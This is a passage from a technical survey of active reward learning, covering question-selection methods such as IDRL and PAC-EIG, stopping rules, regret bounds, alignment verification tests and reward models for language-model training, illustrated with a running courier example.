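When the questions run out, the learner plans for the average reward under the posterior. Lindner and colleagues also considered measuring information about which policy is optimal. That would require tracking a probability for every possible policy, and there are usually far too many. It would also use questions to distinguish between policies whose returns are almost the same.

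The calculation is exact if the learner models the reward as a Gaussian process, in which the rewards of any group of states have a joint Gaussian distribution. If v is the difference between the two policies' visitation frequencies and Σ is the covariance matrix of the rewards, the variance of the difference in return is

vᵀΣv.

In step 2, the learner picks the pair of policies with the largest variance, and in step 3 it picks the question that would leave that variance smallest. A state that both policies visit equally often has a zero in v, so it doesn't affect the variance. For the food robot, v is 0 for the cherry and the pear, 1 for the apple and −1 for the corn. The same formula works for ratings of single states, ratings of whole clips and comparisons, if the learner can treat each answer as a weighted sum of rewards plus Gaussian noise.

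In the courier example, IDRL avoids irrelevant questions but doesn't always choose the best relevant one. At p = 0.9, the risky route is best for every sampled x, so it is the only candidate and there is nothing to ask. At p = 0.4, the risky and sure routes are both candidates, and their returns differ by 0.4x − 4. Information about this difference is equivalent to information about x, so IDRL prefers the more informative question about 8.5 to the question about 10, although only the second would settle the choice. This is because IDRL measures uncertainty about the size of the difference and gives no special weight to its sign, which determines the better route.

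The clearest experimental result comes from a corridor of 13 cells, where a simulated robot has to move forward and stop at a goal. A simulated expert rated short clips of movement, and each method could ask for 20 ratings. Lindner and colleagues then trained a policy on the learned reward and measured its regret for two kinds of robot, a swimmer and a four-legged "ant":

| How the learner chose its questions | Regret, swimmer | Regret, ant |
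|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Expected improvement on the highest rating so far | 12.0 | 17.5 |
| IDRL, candidates updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, candidates updated 4 times | 2.8 | 5 |
| IDRL, candidates updated twice | 5.1 | 8 |
| IDRL, candidates updated once | 7.6 | 12 |

IDRL's reward was not generally more accurate than those learned by the other methods. IDRL's questions first covered clips near the robot's starting position, then clips further along the corridor as the policy improved. The other methods spread their questions over the whole corridor, including parts the current policies never reached.

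The same pattern appeared in small gridworlds, where IDRL found better policies with fewer questions even though its error over the whole environment was usually larger. In another small environment, the agent chose between two paths, and the one with the highest single reward had a lower average reward, so a learner that looked for high rewards asked the wrong questions. In a driving simulator, IDRL did only slightly better than ordinary information gain. Wilde and colleagues' maximum-regret rule did worse there than they had reported. Lindner and colleagues could not establish why, because the original code was not public and their version differed in several ways.

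IDRL takes far more computing time than the other methods. In the corridor, it ran for about 40 hours, while the others took two or three. Finding the candidates only once cut the running time to about 20 hours for the swimmer and 10 for the ant, but the regret was much higher.

Lindner and colleagues also built a version with neural networks and tested it on eight standard simulated robot tasks, with 1,400 comparisons in each. It learned faster on average, but the results varied by task. IDRL was clearly better than its rivals for the one-legged Hopper, about equal for the two-legged Walker2d, and worse than random questions for HalfCheetah. The last result is surprising because HalfCheetah was the only task on which they had tuned the method's settings. They did only five runs per task, so some of the variation may be chance.

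Some of IDRL's advantage may also come from being able to ask about clips of its candidate policies, which the other methods didn't have. Without those clips, IDRL usually did worse, but in one task it did better. The neural version took about 80 hours on a graphics processor, four times as long as the alternatives. That could be worthwhile if an expert's time is scarce, though all the experts in these experiments were simulated. Lindner and colleagues also warn that IDRL learns a reward for a single environment, which may not carry over to others.

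*Which Rewards Matter?* (2025) focuses even more on the policy and doesn't learn a reward model. The learner starts with recorded behaviour that has no rewards, and can get reward labels for only part of it. It chooses the labels that should most improve the policy it trains on the data.

### Letting the user define when two rewards are alike

Someone may want a reward for purposes other than finding the best policy in one environment, such as ranking trajectories correctly or working on a different robot. Ellis and colleagues therefore let the user supply a measure f(w, w′) of how alike two rewards are for the intended use. This measure can equal 1 when both rewards are in the same group of the use's ambiguity tolerance and 0 otherwise, or it can express degrees of likeness.

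Ideally, the learner would choose questions that bring its reward close to the true one under f. Since it doesn't know the true reward, it draws two rewards from its posterior and lets one of them stand in for the truth. The score of a question is

Σ over answers q of E[P(q | w) · P(q | w′) · f(w, w′)] / P(q),

where w and w′ are independent draws from the current posterior and P(q) is the average probability of answer q. The product P(q | w) · P(q | w′) is large only if both rewards predict the answer, so pairs that would remain plausible after the answer count most. The score is the expected likeness of the rewards that remain.

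All the averages use the current posterior, so one set of samples is enough to score every question. The learner doesn't need an optimal policy for each sample unless f requires one. Ordinary information gain is a special case where f is the logarithm of the posterior probability of w after the answer.

For the courier at p = 0.4, let f be 1 if two values of x recommend the same route and 0 otherwise. Two values drawn at random from the interval between 5 and 12 agree 59% of the time. The three questions from the previous section would have these effects:

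| Question | Expected agreement on the route |
|---|---|
| Is x above 7? | 66% |
| Is x above 8.5? | 76% |
| Is x above 10? | 100% |

This measure ranks the question about 10 first, as value of information does. The question about 7 also scores above zero, even though neither answer would change the courier's route, because a "no" would leave no doubt about which route is best. Every x below 7 favours the sure route.

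Giving credit for partial progress can help. The courier's shortcut needed two separate permissions, so each question on its own had no value of information. With f measuring agreement on the best option, the first question raises expected agreement from 62.5% to 75%, so the learner has a reason to ask it.

Ellis and colleagues still choose questions one at a time. This guarantees at least 63% of the best achievable improvement if a question never becomes more useful as other answers arrive. But they acknowledge that common scores for active reward learning don't meet this condition. The shortcut doesn't meet it either, because a yes to one question makes the other more useful.

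The measure f can also reflect where the reward will be used. For example, the questions may come from a simulator while f compares rewards on trajectories from the real robot. Ellis and colleagues tested this with three measures. One is based on whether two rewards predict the same answers to comparisons, another on EPIC distance, and the third, ρ-projection, on whether the rewards give similar choice probabilities over a set of trajectories.

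The simplest experiment used artificial trajectories with 15 features, ten of which clustered around −1 and 1 in the target domain instead of varying smoothly around zero. The learner asked questions in the original domain, and Ellis and colleagues evaluated the learned reward in the target domain. The answer-prediction and ρ-projection versions both beat information gain, and each did best when judged by its own measure. EPIC needs more detail about individual steps than these trajectories contained.

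In the second experiment, a simulated robot arm had to learn where to hold a spoon for a patient. The learner could ask about one model of arm but needed a reward for another, and the reward here was not a weighted sum of features. All three versions beat information gain on all three measures.

The third experiment used comments from Reddit. The learner asked about writing quality in a veterinary forum and had to predict preferences in a philosophy forum. It described each comment by features such as sentiment, readability and relevance to the original post. Both versions that Ellis and colleagues could apply beat information gain. But the answer-prediction version eventually beat the ρ-projection version even on the measure that the ρ-projection version optimises. They suggest this may be because the learner chooses one question at a time, so optimising a measure directly is not always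 the best way to improve it.

Across the experiments, the advantage over information gain was as large as 85%. However, all the answers were simulated, with noise that made about 5% of them disagree with the true reward. The method also requires examples from the target domain before the questions begin. If those examples leave out a situation, the method has no basis for choosing questions about a reward that matters only there.

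*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a related idea to learning from demonstrations, where the learned reward has to work under several transition dynamics. For each set of dynamics, the method estimates how sensitive the optimal policy is to errors in different parts of the reward. It compares this sensitivity with the information gathered so far, then chooses the dynamics with the most left to learn for the next demonstration. In the courier example, an expert demonstration at p = 0.9 would again add no useful information.

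### Information about the learned policy's mistakes

Bajgar and colleagues also work with demonstrations, but they aim for a policy that is reliably good in one environment. The policy should be probably approximately correct (PAC), meaning its regret is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ under the learner's posterior. The learner chooses a starting state, and the expert demonstrates either one action or a whole trajectory from there.

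Bajgar and colleagues show why a learner should not choose demonstrations by how much they reveal about its policy's regret. Suppose the learner's current action returns 0, and there are two alternatives. One returns 50 and the other −100, and the learner considers either equally likely to be the better one. Choosing either has an expected return of −25, so the learner keeps its current action. Its regret is exactly 50 whichever alternative is better. A demonstration therefore adds no information about the regret and scores zero, even though it would show the learner how to gain 50.

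Their solution is to break regret down by state and action. The immediate regret relative to an action is how much better that action would be than the learner's own, if optimal behaviour followed in both cases. It is zero if the action is no better. The learner gives every state and action one of three labels:

- *correct*, if the immediate regret is zero
- *approximately correct*, if it is positive but below ε(1 − γ)
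- *not correct*, if it is ε(1 − γ) or more.

The threshold includes the factor 1 − γ because losing ε(1 − γ) at every step adds up to a discounted total loss of ε. The new score, PAC-EIG, is the expected information gain about all these labels. In the example, the learner doesn't know which alternative should be labeled *not correct*, so a demonstration scores well.

Bajgar and colleagues also define Reward-EIG, the expected information gain about the reward itself. It suits someone who wants to understand the demonstrator, such as a scientist studying what motivates mice in a maze. The two scores can favour different questions, because once the learner knows that one action is worse than another, finding out how much worse adds nothing to PAC-EIG but may add to Reward-EIG.

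PAC-EIG comes with a guarantee. As long as no policy meets the PAC standard, at least one state offers a minimum amount of information about the labels. The learner's initial uncertainty about them is finite, so it can't keep gaining information forever without meeting the standard. For S states and A actions, the expected number of demonstrations is at most

4 ln(3) · S² · A³ · (A − 1)⁴ / [δ · (1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))²],

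where β is again the expert's reliability. Bajgar and colleagues describe this as the first such guarantee for active learning from imperfect demonstrations. They don't claim that the bound is tight, and it is in fact extremely loose. For a 10×10 grid with five actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, it allows about 9 trillion demonstrations. In their experiment with these values, the learner met the standard within 50. The bound is useful mainly because it rules out getting stuck forever on questions that teach nothing.

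A method that Kweon and colleagues proposed in 2023 does get stuck. It asks for demonstrations where the expert's actions are hardest to predict. Bajgar and colleagues tested it in a small grid with mud, water and lava, whose rewards the learner doesn't know, and a "jail" that the agent can never leave. Every action in the jail has the same result, so a Boltzmann-rational expert chooses among them at random, and its choices remain as unpredictable as possible however many demonstrations the learner sees. The learner asked for a demonstration in the jail every time and learned nothing. The method counts uncertainty about the answer, H(q), but doesn't subtract the part that would remain if the learner knew the reward, as the information-gain formula does. With PAC-EIG or Reward-EIG, the learner found an optimal policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 trials.

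A method from 2009 has a different flaw, because it targets uncertainty about the expert's action probabilities. Suppose one action is worth either 5 or 7 and its alternative is worth 1. The first action is better either way, but a Boltzmann-rational expert would choose it more often if it were worth 7. The method can therefore select a question about this state over one about a state where the better action is still unknown.

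The two gridworlds from the previous section help show when targeting regret is useful. In the gridworld with two starting places, the successful method was a weighted version of PAC-EIG, which multiplies the immediate regret in each state by how often the learner's policy is expected to visit that state. Without the weights, PAC-EIG did only about as well as Reward-EIG and value-at-risk. In the other gridworld, Reward-EIG did about as well as the regret-based score at learning the reward and reducing regret.

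This difference makes sense because an agent that can start anywhere has to act well everywhere, so most of the reward affects some decision. With only two starting places, much of the grid hardly matters, and the weights direct questions away from it. The evidence is limited to small grids with simulated experts whose reliability the learner knew. Computing the extra score added almost nothing to the running time, because sampling from the posterior took nearly all of it, up to about five minutes per question.

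### Asking about what earlier teaching missed

These methods all rely on the learner's posterior to show where it is uncertain. But the posterior may be confident and wrong if the person who provided the earlier data wasn't paying attention to everything. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (October 2026) give the example of someone teaching a robot to carry a mug of coffee. The teacher keeps the mug away from a laptop but forgets about its distance from a person nearby. A robot that treats every aspect of the demonstrations as deliberate may conclude that this distance doesn't matter, and then has to use its first questions to correct the mistake.

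The robot therefore sorts the features into three groups before it asks anything:

| Group | How the robot identifies it | What the robot assumes before asking |
|---|---|---|
| Well taught | Statistical patterns in the demonstrations | What the demonstrations suggest |
| Underspecified | Statistical patterns in the demonstrations | Nothing about the weight |
| Irrelevant | A language model's judgement | A weight close to zero |

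The robot then scores questions by ordinary information gain about all the weights. Its starting beliefs leave most of the uncertainty in the underspecified features, so the most informative questions are usually about those features.

Merker and her colleagues tested this in two simulated scenes, one with a utensil near a stove and one with a cup of coffee. Each scene had four relevant features and four distractors, such as the distance to a banana. They tested 20 combinations in which the demonstrations underspecified one or two relevant features, and measured the true reward of the trajectories that the learned reward ranked highest. The new method beat standard information gain by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain, 30.8%, came after four questions in the stove scene, when the demonstrations underspecified both the distance to a person and whether the utensil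 pointed at that person.

Changing the posterior mattered more than choosing questions about the underspecified features. One comparison method kept the original posterior but scored questions only by what they revealed about those features, and it recovered the reward more slowly. Another method corrected only the irrelevant features. It did better than the standard method but worse than the full version, which suggests that much of the benefit came from discarding misleading evidence about features the teacher had neglected.

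The robot can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about and ask them to focus on it. In simulations with one underspecified feature, performance peaked after a few questions and then declined. The simulated people considered only the named feature, so their answers gave no information about how to balance it against the others.

In a user study with the coffee scene, twelve people answered ten questions in each of two tasks under every condition. The corrected beliefs and the explanations each improved the learned reward significantly, and the combination worked best. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the reported workload from about 25 to about 17 on a 100-point scale, but participants did not significantly prefer having explanations. One found the robot easier to teach when its uncertainty was clear, while another preferred to balance the features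 personally.

Another test involved a knife in a kitchen. When the demonstrations had neglected the blade's distance from a cat, the standard method still chose paths that brought the blade closer to the cat, while the new method kept it away. When the demonstrations had instead neglected the blade's direction, all the methods produced similar paths, partly because the blade's direction already varied a lot across the available trajectories.

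In the user study, the robot started with the correct sorting of features, and the initial demonstrations came from a simulator. The study therefore shows what the method can do when the features are sorted correctly, but not how often the robot would sort them correctly with real teachers. In the simulations, the robot sometimes classed a well-taught feature as underspecified. It then discarded good evidence and did worse at first, until the answers to its questions made up for the loss.

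Calling a relevant feature irrelevant may be more serious. The robot starts out confident that the feature's weight is close to zero, so choosing questions by information gain leads it to ask about other features. If it doesn't tell people which features to focus on, an answer may still reveal the mistake, for instance when someone rejects a path that passes too close to them. But if it asks them to focus on the underspecified features, it assumes they ignore all others and leaves those out when it interprets their answers, so no answer counts as evidence about the feature it got wrong.

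The procedure also leans towards this error. The robot asks a language model ten times whether a feature is relevant, with instructions to label it irrelevant if its effect is unclear. A six-to-four vote is enough to class the feature as irrelevant, and still pulls its weight towards zero at 60% of full strength. Merker and her colleagues acknowledge that sorting mistakes carry through to the learned reward, and leave it to future work to revise the sorting as answers arrive. Until then, it would be safer to class doubtful features as underspecified, since a mistake there adds some questions but the answers can correct it.

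## Deciding when enough has been learned

For the courier at p = 0.5, the learner can stop once it knows that x is above 8, because the regret is then zero even though x could still be anything from 8 to 12. Usually, though, another question might still help a little, so the learner needs a rule for deciding whether to ask it.

### Three stopping rules

The strictest rule is to stop once the worst-case regret falls below a chosen tolerance. This rule needs no probabilities, but the true reward must be in the feasible set. Because minimax regret takes a long time to compute, Regan and Boutilier suggest checking it only after every few questions. Lazzati and Metelli warn that the available feedback may never bring the worst case below the tolerance, in which case the learner has to find more feedback or accept a weaker guarantee. *Regret-Based (ε,δ)-optimal Stopping Criteria for Bayesian Optimization*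 (2026) uses a similar rule when searching for the maximum of an unknown function, stopping once an upper bound on the regret is below ε.

A learner with a posterior can use a less strict rule. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let a robot stop asking for demonstrations when

P(regret ≤ ε | demonstrations) ≥ α.

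The PAC standard of Bajgar and colleagues has the same form. Suppose ε is 0.1, α is 95%, and the courier has learned that x is above 7.7. If every value from there up to 12 is equally likely, the risky route has only a 2.3% chance of losing more than 0.1, so the courier stops. Under the worst-case rule it would ask again, because the minimax regret is still 0.14. The posterior rule asks fewer questions because it ignores unlikely rewards, but this means it also depends on the prior and on the model of how people answer.

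The last rule is to stop when asking any remaining question would take more from the return than its answer is expected to add. At p = 0.5, with every x from 5 to 12 equally likely, asking whether x is above 8 improves the expected return by 0.32. If asking takes 0.5 from the return, the courier should take the risky route without asking, although it could lose 1.5. Over a hundred trips, the same answer improves the expected return by 32, so the courier should ask. The rule therefore requires an estimate of how often the learner will use the answer, and it doesn't guarantee low regret. It can also stop too early if the learner evaluates questions one at a time, as in the shortcut example.

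Bıyık and colleagues proved a version of this rule for learners that choose questions by information gain. Such a learner should stop exactly when every question's cost exceeds its information gain. But this rule can keep a learner asking after it knows enough to make a good decision. Once the courier knows that x is between 8 and 12, asking whether it is above 10 still gives a full bit of information, and so does every later question that halves the interval. If answers are error-free and each question costs half a bit, the courier never stops asking, although no answer can change its route. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) tested the rule with simulated users in four environments and found that it gave a nearly optimal total of information minus cost, which doesn't measure how well the robot then behaved.

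### Bounding regret from a few demonstrations

To use the posterior rule, the learner has to estimate its regret without knowing the true reward. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, did this for any policy by computing its value-at-risk, which Brown, Cui and Niekum later used to choose questions. If the learner samples 1,000 rewards from the posterior and computes the policy's regret under each, the 950th smallest regret estimates the 95% value-at-risk, which the true regret has a 5% chance of exceeding. Brown and Niekum report the 961st instead, to be 95% confident that random sampling hasn't made the estimate too low. More samples would shrink this margin but wouldn't correct a wrong prior or a wrong model of the demonstrator.

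They tested the method on 200 random gridworlds. The bound averaged 0.94 from a single demonstration and was at least as high as the true regret in about 98% of trials. An earlier bound by Syed and Schapire gave 143 from the same amount of data and would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94. The earlier bound is looser partly because it must hold for every possible reward, including ones the demonstrations make very unlikely.

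In a driving simulator, Brown and Niekum used one demonstration of safe driving to rank three policies. One drove safely but preferred the right lane, one changed lanes at random, and one tried to hit other cars. Their method ranked them correctly, but a worst-case bound that compared only how often each feature occurred ranked the safe policy last, because its lane use differed from the demonstration more than the other policies' collisions did.

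Trinh and colleagues turned these bounds into a stopping rule. They divided the regret by the regret of a random policy, so a threshold of 0.1 allows a tenth of the random policy's regret. They compared the rule with two simpler ones. Under the convergence rule, the robot stops when its policy hasn't changed for several demonstrations. Under the validation rule, it holds out some demonstrations and stops when its policy matches all of them.

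In simulations, the regret rule was nearly always right about when the robot had learned enough. The convergence rule was right less often, since a policy can stay the same just because the latest demonstrations repeat what the robot already knows. The validation rule was about as accurate as the regret rule but needed more demonstrations. The robot can't learn from the demonstrations held back for validation, and its actions must match them exactly, even where another action would be just as good.

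Eleven people then taught the robot in two simulated environments:

| Stopping rule | Share of states demonstrated, gridworld | Share of states demonstrated, driving |
|---|---|---|
| Regret bound | 22% | 25% |
| Convergence | 45% | 69% |
| Validation | 64% | 60% |

Participants had to demonstrate much less under the regret rule. They also rated the resulting policies slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

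### Why accurate predictions are not enough

A more common test is to hold out some of the person's answers and check how many the learned reward predicts. A reward can predict them all and still lead to a worse decision. If x is 10, a learner that estimates it as 7 predicts every error-free comparison of finished trips, but at p = 0.5 it takes the sure route and loses 1.

Accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight, while regret depends on how much payoff each mistake loses. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026) expresses this exactly for a language-model agent that decides when to stop acquiring tools. The agent's regret is the sum of its wrong decisions to stop or continue, each weighted by the difference between the best payoffs available from the two options. An agent that makes many mistakes with small losses can therefore have lower regret than one that makes a single mistake with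 a large loss.

A learner that picks the option with the highest estimated return may also pick one whose value it has overestimated. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that more data may not help. In the paper, rewards are weighted sums of known features, and the weights are fitted to Bradley–Terry comparisons by maximum likelihood, which picks the weights that make the observed answers most probable. The fitted reward becomes accurate on the kinds of comparison that the data contain. But in one problem with four actions, choosing the action with the highest fitted reward has an expected loss of at least 0.1, however many comparisons the learner sees.

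For example, the ferry is worth 3, and at p = 0.3 the sure route is best, at 4. Suppose the data contain thousands of comparisons between ordinary trips but only one between the ferry and a sure trip. Under the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, the ferry wins that comparison 27% of the time. When it does, maximum likelihood gives the ferry the highest value the learner allows, since every increase makes this one answer more probable. The courier then takes the ferry and loses 1, so its expected loss is at least 0.27, no matter how many comparisons of the other trips are collected. The mistake would hardly show up on a test set with the same mix of comparisons.

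Low error limits regret if the error is low for every policy the learner might choose. If the learner's estimate of each policy's expected return is within ε of the truth, its regret is at most 2ε, because it can overestimate its own choice by ε and underestimate the best policy by ε. A low average error over the test set does not guarantee this limit.

Zhu and colleagues obtained a guarantee under a weaker condition by making the learner pessimistic. It considers all the weights that fit the data reasonably well, gives each policy the lowest return that any of them allows, and chooses the policy with the highest of these minimums. After one lucky win, the ferry could still be worth much less than 4, so the courier takes the sure route. With n comparisons and d features, the loss is then, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

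C · Λ · √[(d + ln(1/δ)) / n],

where C depends on the size of the rewards and Λ is small if the comparisons cover the features of the best policy well. The data don't need to cover bad policies equally well, because pessimism already discourages the learner from choosing options it knows little about. Zhu and colleagues also proved that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

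Experiments with language models also show that accuracy does not reliably predict regret. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on data with different shares of reversed labels and used each in turn as the true reward. The rank correlation between a model's accuracy and the performance of a policy optimised for it was 0.75 when the policy picked the best of several responses and 0.61 with reinforcement learning. Models with similar accuracy sometimes led to quite different regret.

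Some tasks are easy even when learning the reward is hard. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) constructs a case in which the same response is good under every candidate reward, so a system can act well without any training data. Yet a system that optimises a reward fitted to data can choose the wrong response every time.

### Testing whether a robot shares someone's values

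A person may also want to check a robot that someone else has trained. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) compares this to a driving test. The examiner wants to know whether the robot's policy is optimal under the examiner's reward, and doesn't need to know the robot's exact reward.

Their test starts from the set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal. If rewards are weighted sums of known features, each comparison between two actions divides the space of possible weights in two, and one half favours the policy's action. The set is the intersection of these half-spaces. To exclude the all-zero reward and others that leave good and bad actions tied, Brown and colleagues require strict inequalities. For each state s, each action a that is best under the examiner's reward, and each worse action b, the robot's weights w must satisfy

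w · [Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)] > 0,

where Φ(s, a) lists the expected discounted feature totals from taking action a and then following the examiner's best policy. They proved that if all these conditions hold, every policy that is optimal for the robot is also optimal for the examiner.

The test can be short because many of the conditions are redundant. Suppose the sure outcome has a value of 4, the bad outcome has a value of 0, and the examiner values a good trip at x = 10. The couriers will work at three depots, where p is 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. The examiner would take the sure route at the first depot and the risky route at the other two. To make the same choices, a courier must value a good trip at less than 13.33 for the first depot, more than 8 for the second and more than 4.44 for the third. The second condition implies the third, so two questions are enough. A courier that values a good trip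 at 9 passes, although the examiner values it at 10. In larger problems, linear programming removes the redundant conditions.

The examiner can check the conditions by asking for the robot's weights, its rewards or values in enough states, or its preferences between trajectories. In a gridworld with an island surrounded by water, two preference questions were enough to verify any robot that met the assumptions.

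Brown and colleagues also tried a simulated driving task in which the examiner couldn't write down a reward. They inferred the reward from the examiner's answers to preference questions and built the test from that. With simulated examiners, the best tests classified every robot correctly, and one of them used only six of the 100 preferences collected. In a small pilot with real people's answers, the test was only 72% accurate, which suggests that finding out what the examiner wants may be harder than writing a short test.

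The proof assumes that the robot acts optimally for some reward, evaluates behaviour by the same features as the examiner, and answers questions in line with what it will actually do. If the examiner can only ask which action the robot would take, no test can establish exact alignment, because a robot that acts partly at random may give a good answer and later do something else. Brown and colleagues tried several ways of choosing such questions. The most accurate one took them from trajectories designed to teach the examiner's reward. It was nearly perfect on random grids, but a few bad policies can still pass.

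In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) propose a test that doesn't need the system to have a reward. They describe the intended behaviour by many separate requirements, each with its own measure of loss, range of situations and maximum acceptable loss. For a self-driving car, one requirement might concern ordinary driving and another collisions in rare hazards. Doing better than necessary on one requirement doesn't make up for failing another. The developer trains the system on some requirements, then tests it on others drawn at random from the same collection.

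Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's theorem gives a sufficient number of tests. Losses range from 0 to 1, and a system's score is the average squared excess over the acceptable loss. To estimate, within 0.1 and with 95% confidence, how much worse the system scores on the whole collection than on its training requirements, their simpler method uses 3,506 new requirements and 70,120 examples. Even a score of 0.1 is a weak guarantee, since it allows complete failure on one requirement in ten. They leave open how to choose requirements that capture what people want, and a system can pass every test and still fail in a way that no requirement covers.

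### When the true reward is not among the candidates

All three stopping rules fail if the learner has wrongly ruled out the true reward. Suppose x is really 3, but the courier assumes it is between 5 and 12. At p = 0.9, the risky route looks best for every x in that range. The minimax regret is zero, the posterior probability of zero regret is 100%, and no question has any value. The courier therefore asks nothing and takes the risky route, which is worth 2.7, losing 1.3 per trip compared with the sure route, which is worth 4.

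A wrong model of the person can cause the same kind of failure even if the true reward is among the candidates. Brown and Niekum tested this with demonstrators who acted at random 20% of the time. The learner's bounds on regret were accurate when it assumed the demonstrators were moderately reliable, but when it assumed they were almost perfect, the bounds were tighter and often lower than the true regret. In a similar test by Trinh and colleagues, the robot stopped too early in fewer than 5% of cases as long as less than about 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal. In their user study, 14% of people's demonstrations in the gridworld and 8% in the driving task were suboptimal, so real teachers may not be far from that limit.

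Weaker assumptions about the person lead to weaker guarantees. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning to act well. If the observer assumes only that the person's average regret falls towards zero, it generally can't recover the whole reward, because the person may reveal too little about how they rank bad actions. If it assumes Boltzmann rationality, it can bound its largest error in terms of how often the person visited each state. But a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would already know the value of every action, which is unrealistic for a learner. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) instead allows several sources of preferences to be wrong by a limited total amount, and proves regret bounds that depend on that limit, which someone still has to choose.

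Some mistakes can be detected. If a judge assumed to be error-free says that a sure trip beats a good one, x must be below 4, but no value in the courier's range is that low. The feasible set is then empty, so at least one assumption must be wrong.

With a noisy judge, a run of answers that is improbable under every candidate is a sign of a problem. If x is 3 and β is 1, a good trip beats a sure one in only about three of ten comparisons. If x were 5, the chance of three or fewer wins in ten would be about 0.5%, and it would be even lower for higher values of x. The posterior alone wouldn't reveal the problem, because it only compares the candidates with one another. It would concentrate more and more tightly just above 5, even though x is 3. The learner therefore also has to check whether its best candidate predicts the answers reasonably well. Brown and colleagues cite work by Bobu and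 colleagues on robots that detect when their existing features can't explain a person's input, then ask for new input to learn the missing features.

The learner sees these signs only if it asks questions. At p = 0.9, the courier's calculations give it no reason to ask, so it has to set aside a few questions as checks even though their estimated value is zero. It can also hold back some of an expert's decisions, preferably from the situations where the courier will work, and compare them with its own. If a reliable expert repeatedly takes the sure route at p = 0.9, something is wrong. A person has to judge these disagreements, because the expert always looks mistaken under the courier's learned reward.

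*Self-Certification of Representation Adequacy* (2026) calculates when an outside check is worthwhile. In its model, an agent's internal description of its task is either adequate or not, with equal probability. A perfect outside check is worth most when the agent's own data would look the same in both cases. Its value falls to zero as the data become able to distinguish the two cases. The courier at p = 0.9 needs such a check because it has collected no data that could reveal its mistake.

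## Which reward errors matter when training language models

Developers of language models also learn rewards from human comparisons, and they often use the same learned reward in several ways. The prompt is the state, and the complete answer is the action. In the simplest version, each task ends after one answer, so transition dynamics don't matter. Which errors matter then depends mainly on how the developer uses the reward.

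### Training a reward model and using it

The standard procedure, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Direct Preference Optimization*, begins with a language model that has already learned from examples of good answers. The model writes two answers to each prompt x, and a person picks the better one. The developer then copies the language model, adds an output layer that produces a single number r(x, y) for an answer y, and trains this reward model to minimise the average of

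−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)).

Here y₁ is the answer the person preferred, y₂ is the other one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The σ term is the Bradley–Terry probability of the person's choice with β = 1, so minimizing this loss is again maximum likelihood. The loss is 0.31 if the preferred answer scores 1 higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores 1 lower.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, mention several uses for the finished reward model, including these three:

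- In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to a prompt and the user receives the one with the highest score. The language model itself doesn't change.
- In reinforcement learning, the developer trains the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this training.
- In data filtering, the developer scores a collection of answers and keeps the good ones as training data.

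For reinforcement learning, the goal is to find the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π_ref is the reference model and λ is the weight of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the language model close to the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the model from giving the same few high-scoring answers every time.

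### A shift that comparisons cannot detect

Suppose we add an amount f(x), which depends only on the prompt x, to the reward of every answer. People only compare answers to the same prompt, so f(x) cancels in the difference r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂). The comparison probabilities therefore stay the same, and even unlimited comparisons can't determine f.

The best policy for the penalised goal doesn't change either. Rafailov and colleagues use the known formula for this policy,

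π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding f(x) multiplies the numerator by exp(f(x)/λ) for every answer. It multiplies Z(x) by the same factor, so the two cancel.

The shift is also harmless if training stops before it reaches the best policy. The shift adds the same amount, the average of f(x) over the prompts, to every policy's penalised goal, so it can't change which of two policies is better. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) shows that the shift also leaves the best policy unchanged when the training goal rewards variety in the answers instead of closeness to a reference model.

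Shifting the reward by a different amount for each prompt is potential shaping in a single-step task. In the earlier theory, the potential had to be equal at all starting states because a judge could compare complete trajectories that began in different states. Here nobody compares answers to different prompts, so each prompt can have its own shift.

Rafailov and colleagues used this freedom to do without a separate reward model. Solving the formula for the reward gives

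r(x, y) = λ · log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + λ · log Z(x).

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it can be dropped. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), puts the remaining term into the comparison loss and trains the language model directly on people's choices. They proved that, under mild assumptions, adding a term that depends only on the prompt can put any reward in this form, so the method doesn't limit which preferences the model can learn.

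Filtering can be more sensitive to reward errors. Suppose a courier asks a language model which way to go when p is 0.5 and x is 10. The model could recommend the ferry, the sure route or the risky route, which are worth 3, 4 and 5. A reward model trained on comparisons could equally well learn scores of 0, 1 and 2. Best-of-n picks the risky route with either set of scores. But a developer who keeps every answer that scores above 3.5 would keep two answers with the first set and none with the second. A single threshold for all prompts therefore depends on the absolute level of the scores, which the comparisons don't determine. Keeping the best answer to each prompt avoids this problem.

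### Errors in the gaps between answers

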